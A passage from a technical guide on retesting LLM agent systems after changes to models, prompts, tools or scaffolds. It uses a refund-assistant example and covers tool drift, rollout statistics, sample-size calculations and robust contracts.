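In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated recorded requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and seven tools changed their responses although their version numbers were fixed. A team can retest a tool the same way by saving its answers to a set of requests and comparing new answers with them, ignoring parts that always vary, such as timestamps. In an experiment with swapped tools, this check reduced the number of affected agent tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agent's task success score was the same with and without the check, so the score alone would not have revealed the harm. The check misses changes to behavior that the saved requests don't test,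 as well as side effects that leave the answer unchanged.

A changed default can reverse the effect of a request. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent the same request for a new code repository to two official versions of GitHub's server. The request did not specify visibility, so version 1.3 made the repository public and version 1.4 made it private. When the request asked for a private repository, both versions created one. Two versions of a database server had the same description, but in read-only mode the older one let a request alter data and the newer one rejected it.

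The switch can happen while a request waits for approval. Kim and Kang updated a test tool during such a delay, and all 12 waiting requests took effect under the new default. The refund scaffold should therefore state every value that matters and ask for approval again if the payment tool changes while a request is waiting.

The scaffold's developers cannot count on the model to notice a changed tool. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment with planted tool faults in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. If the lookup tool began returning prices before discounts, a price of $30 instead of $24 would look normal.

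### A retesting procedure

The incidents suggest a routine for every change, including small ones:

1. Record the version of the model, the prompt, the settings, the scaffold and each tool, together with the test results that belong to that combination.
2. List what the change could affect. Start with the contracts that mention the changed part, then look for anything that reads its output or checks its errors.
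3. Rerun the changed component's own tests.
4. Run it together with the parts on the list.
5. Release it to a small share of users, and decide beforehand which result will stop the release.
6. Keep the old version ready, and test the switch back to it.

For the refund assistant, the third and fourth steps could look like this:

| Change | Component test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or edited prompt | Error rate for each type of order | Model with judge, and model with the code that reads its replies |
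| New lookup tool | Saved requests and answers | A price passed from the lookup tool to a trial payment |
| New scaffold | Ordinary software tests | Whole conversations, including one that resumes after an hour |

Gradual release limits the damage from a bad change but detects only large effects quickly. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and gives the new model 1 percent of them, the model handles ten a day. A model that fails a fifth of the time has an 89 percent chance of making at least one error on the first day. A rise in the failure rate from 0.5 to 1 percent could go unnoticed for a year. The developers also have to measure the right thing. OpenAI first tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users and counted their approval in the update's favor.

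Rolling back to an earlier version is also a change. For example, if an operator returns from version 1.4 of GitHub's server to version 1.3 before a request formed for 1.4 runs, that request creates a public repository. For the same reason, the shop should finish or cancel its pending refunds before switching back.

### How many tests reveal a doubled failure rate

Suppose the old model fails in 0.5 percent of cases and the shop wants to know if a new one fails in 1 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal (95 percent confidence, one-sided), and it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. The number of cases for each model is then

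n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,680.

The shop would expect about 18 errors from the old model and 37 from the new one. At this sample size it would still miss the doubling one time in five.

Labelling 3,680 conversations at a minute each would take about 61 hours, but the shop can avoid most of that work. It can replay the same conversations through both models and have a program compare the chosen items. Where the models choose the same item, both are right or both are wrong, so the case cannot affect the difference between their failure rates. If they disagree in 2 percent of conversations, staff have to label only about 74. This method doesn't measure either model's own failure rate, because both may make the same errors in conversations that nobody labelled.

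Smaller rises quickly require too many cases to detect. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, the same formula gives about 68,000 cases for each model. Ten updates that each add 0.05 percentage points would double the failure rate from 0.5 to 1 percent, although each would almost certainly pass a comparison with the version before it. The shop should therefore also compare every new version with one fixed older version.

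### Full or partial retesting

Partial retesting relies on the list in the second step, and the incidents happened where such a list would probably have been incomplete, because a change to workload balancing does not look like a threat to the quality of a model's answers. Full retesting does not need the list, but it can be expensive for coding agents. Detecting a fall in success from 30 to 27 percent, with the same confidence and power, takes about 2,800 independent runs of each version. At 668,000 tokens a run, that is 1.9 billion tokens per release. The five coding scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and the team suggests that cost is the likely reason automated checks leave out full benchmark runs. At 18 releases a week, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would also stop about one harmless release every week.

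A rough calculation can help the shop choose between partial tests and a full replay. Suppose one scaffold change in 50 doubles the refund assistant's error rate, partial tests miss it, and the shop takes 30 days to notice. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and the change adds five errors a day at $24 each, it loses $3,600, or an average of $72 for every change it makes. A full replay would need 7,360 model calls and about an hour and a quarter of labelling. At half a cent a call and $25 an hour, it would cost about $68, nearly the same as the average loss. If a fault could stay hidden for three months, as the one in OpenAI's coding agent did, the full replay would be clearly cheaper.

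Evidence on coding agents supports putting more effort into renewing contracts after model changes than after scaffold changes. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), two agents with the same model but different scaffolds agreed on 85 to 93 percent of tasks, while agents with the same scaffold but different models agreed on 47 to 88 percent. Developers still need to check scaffold changes, because even at 93 percent agreement, outcomes differ on seven tasks in a hundred.

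A sensible compromise is to run partial tests on every change, and the full set on every new model and on each week's accumulated changes. If the weekly test fails, developers can remove half of the changes and retest, repeating this until they find the cause. Testing changes together would also have suited the GPT-4o update, whose parts had each looked good alone. When a combination of changes causes the problem, the search may not find a single cause, and developers may have to withdraw several changes at once.

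### Contracts that weaken gradually

Until a change has been retested, the system may run with an assumption that is slightly false. An ordinary contract then guarantees nothing, so if the drone's height readings are off by 3.1 metres when the limit is 3, its controller no longer has to keep it within 5 metres of its set height.

Bensalem and colleagues propose robust contracts, whose guarantee weakens at most in proportion to the violation. For the drone, such a contract could guarantee that the drone stays within 5 + 2ε metres if the readings are off by 3 + ε metres. With an error of 3.1 metres, the limit becomes 5.2 metres. The controller's maker would have to justify the factor of 2 and state the largest ε for which it holds.

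The proposal needs a way to measure how far an assumption is from being true. Height can be measured in metres, and the mix of inputs as a percentage. The document reader already has a robust guarantee, because its failure rate rises by 0.19 points for each additional percentage point of long documents, as long as its separate rates for short and long documents stay the same.

No suitable measure exists for how much two customer messages differ in meaning. "Refund the kettle, not the toaster" and "Refund the toaster, not the kettle" contain the same words but ask for opposite things. "My kettle came smashed" and "The thing for boiling water arrived in pieces" share almost no words but ask for the same refund. A measure that counts changed words would put the first pair close together and the second pair far apart. According to Bensalem and colleagues, existing methods can certify that a model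 tolerates a limited number of altered tokens, but they do not establish whether two plans mean the same thing.

A measure of changes in meaning would also have to reflect the harm they cause. Swapping "kettle" for "toaster" does little harm if both cost $24, but much more if the toaster costs $240. Even with such a measure, a robust contract would cover only changes in the component's surroundings. If the shop replaces the model itself, the factor that links a violation to the weakened guarantee may change, so the shop would have to remeasure it too.
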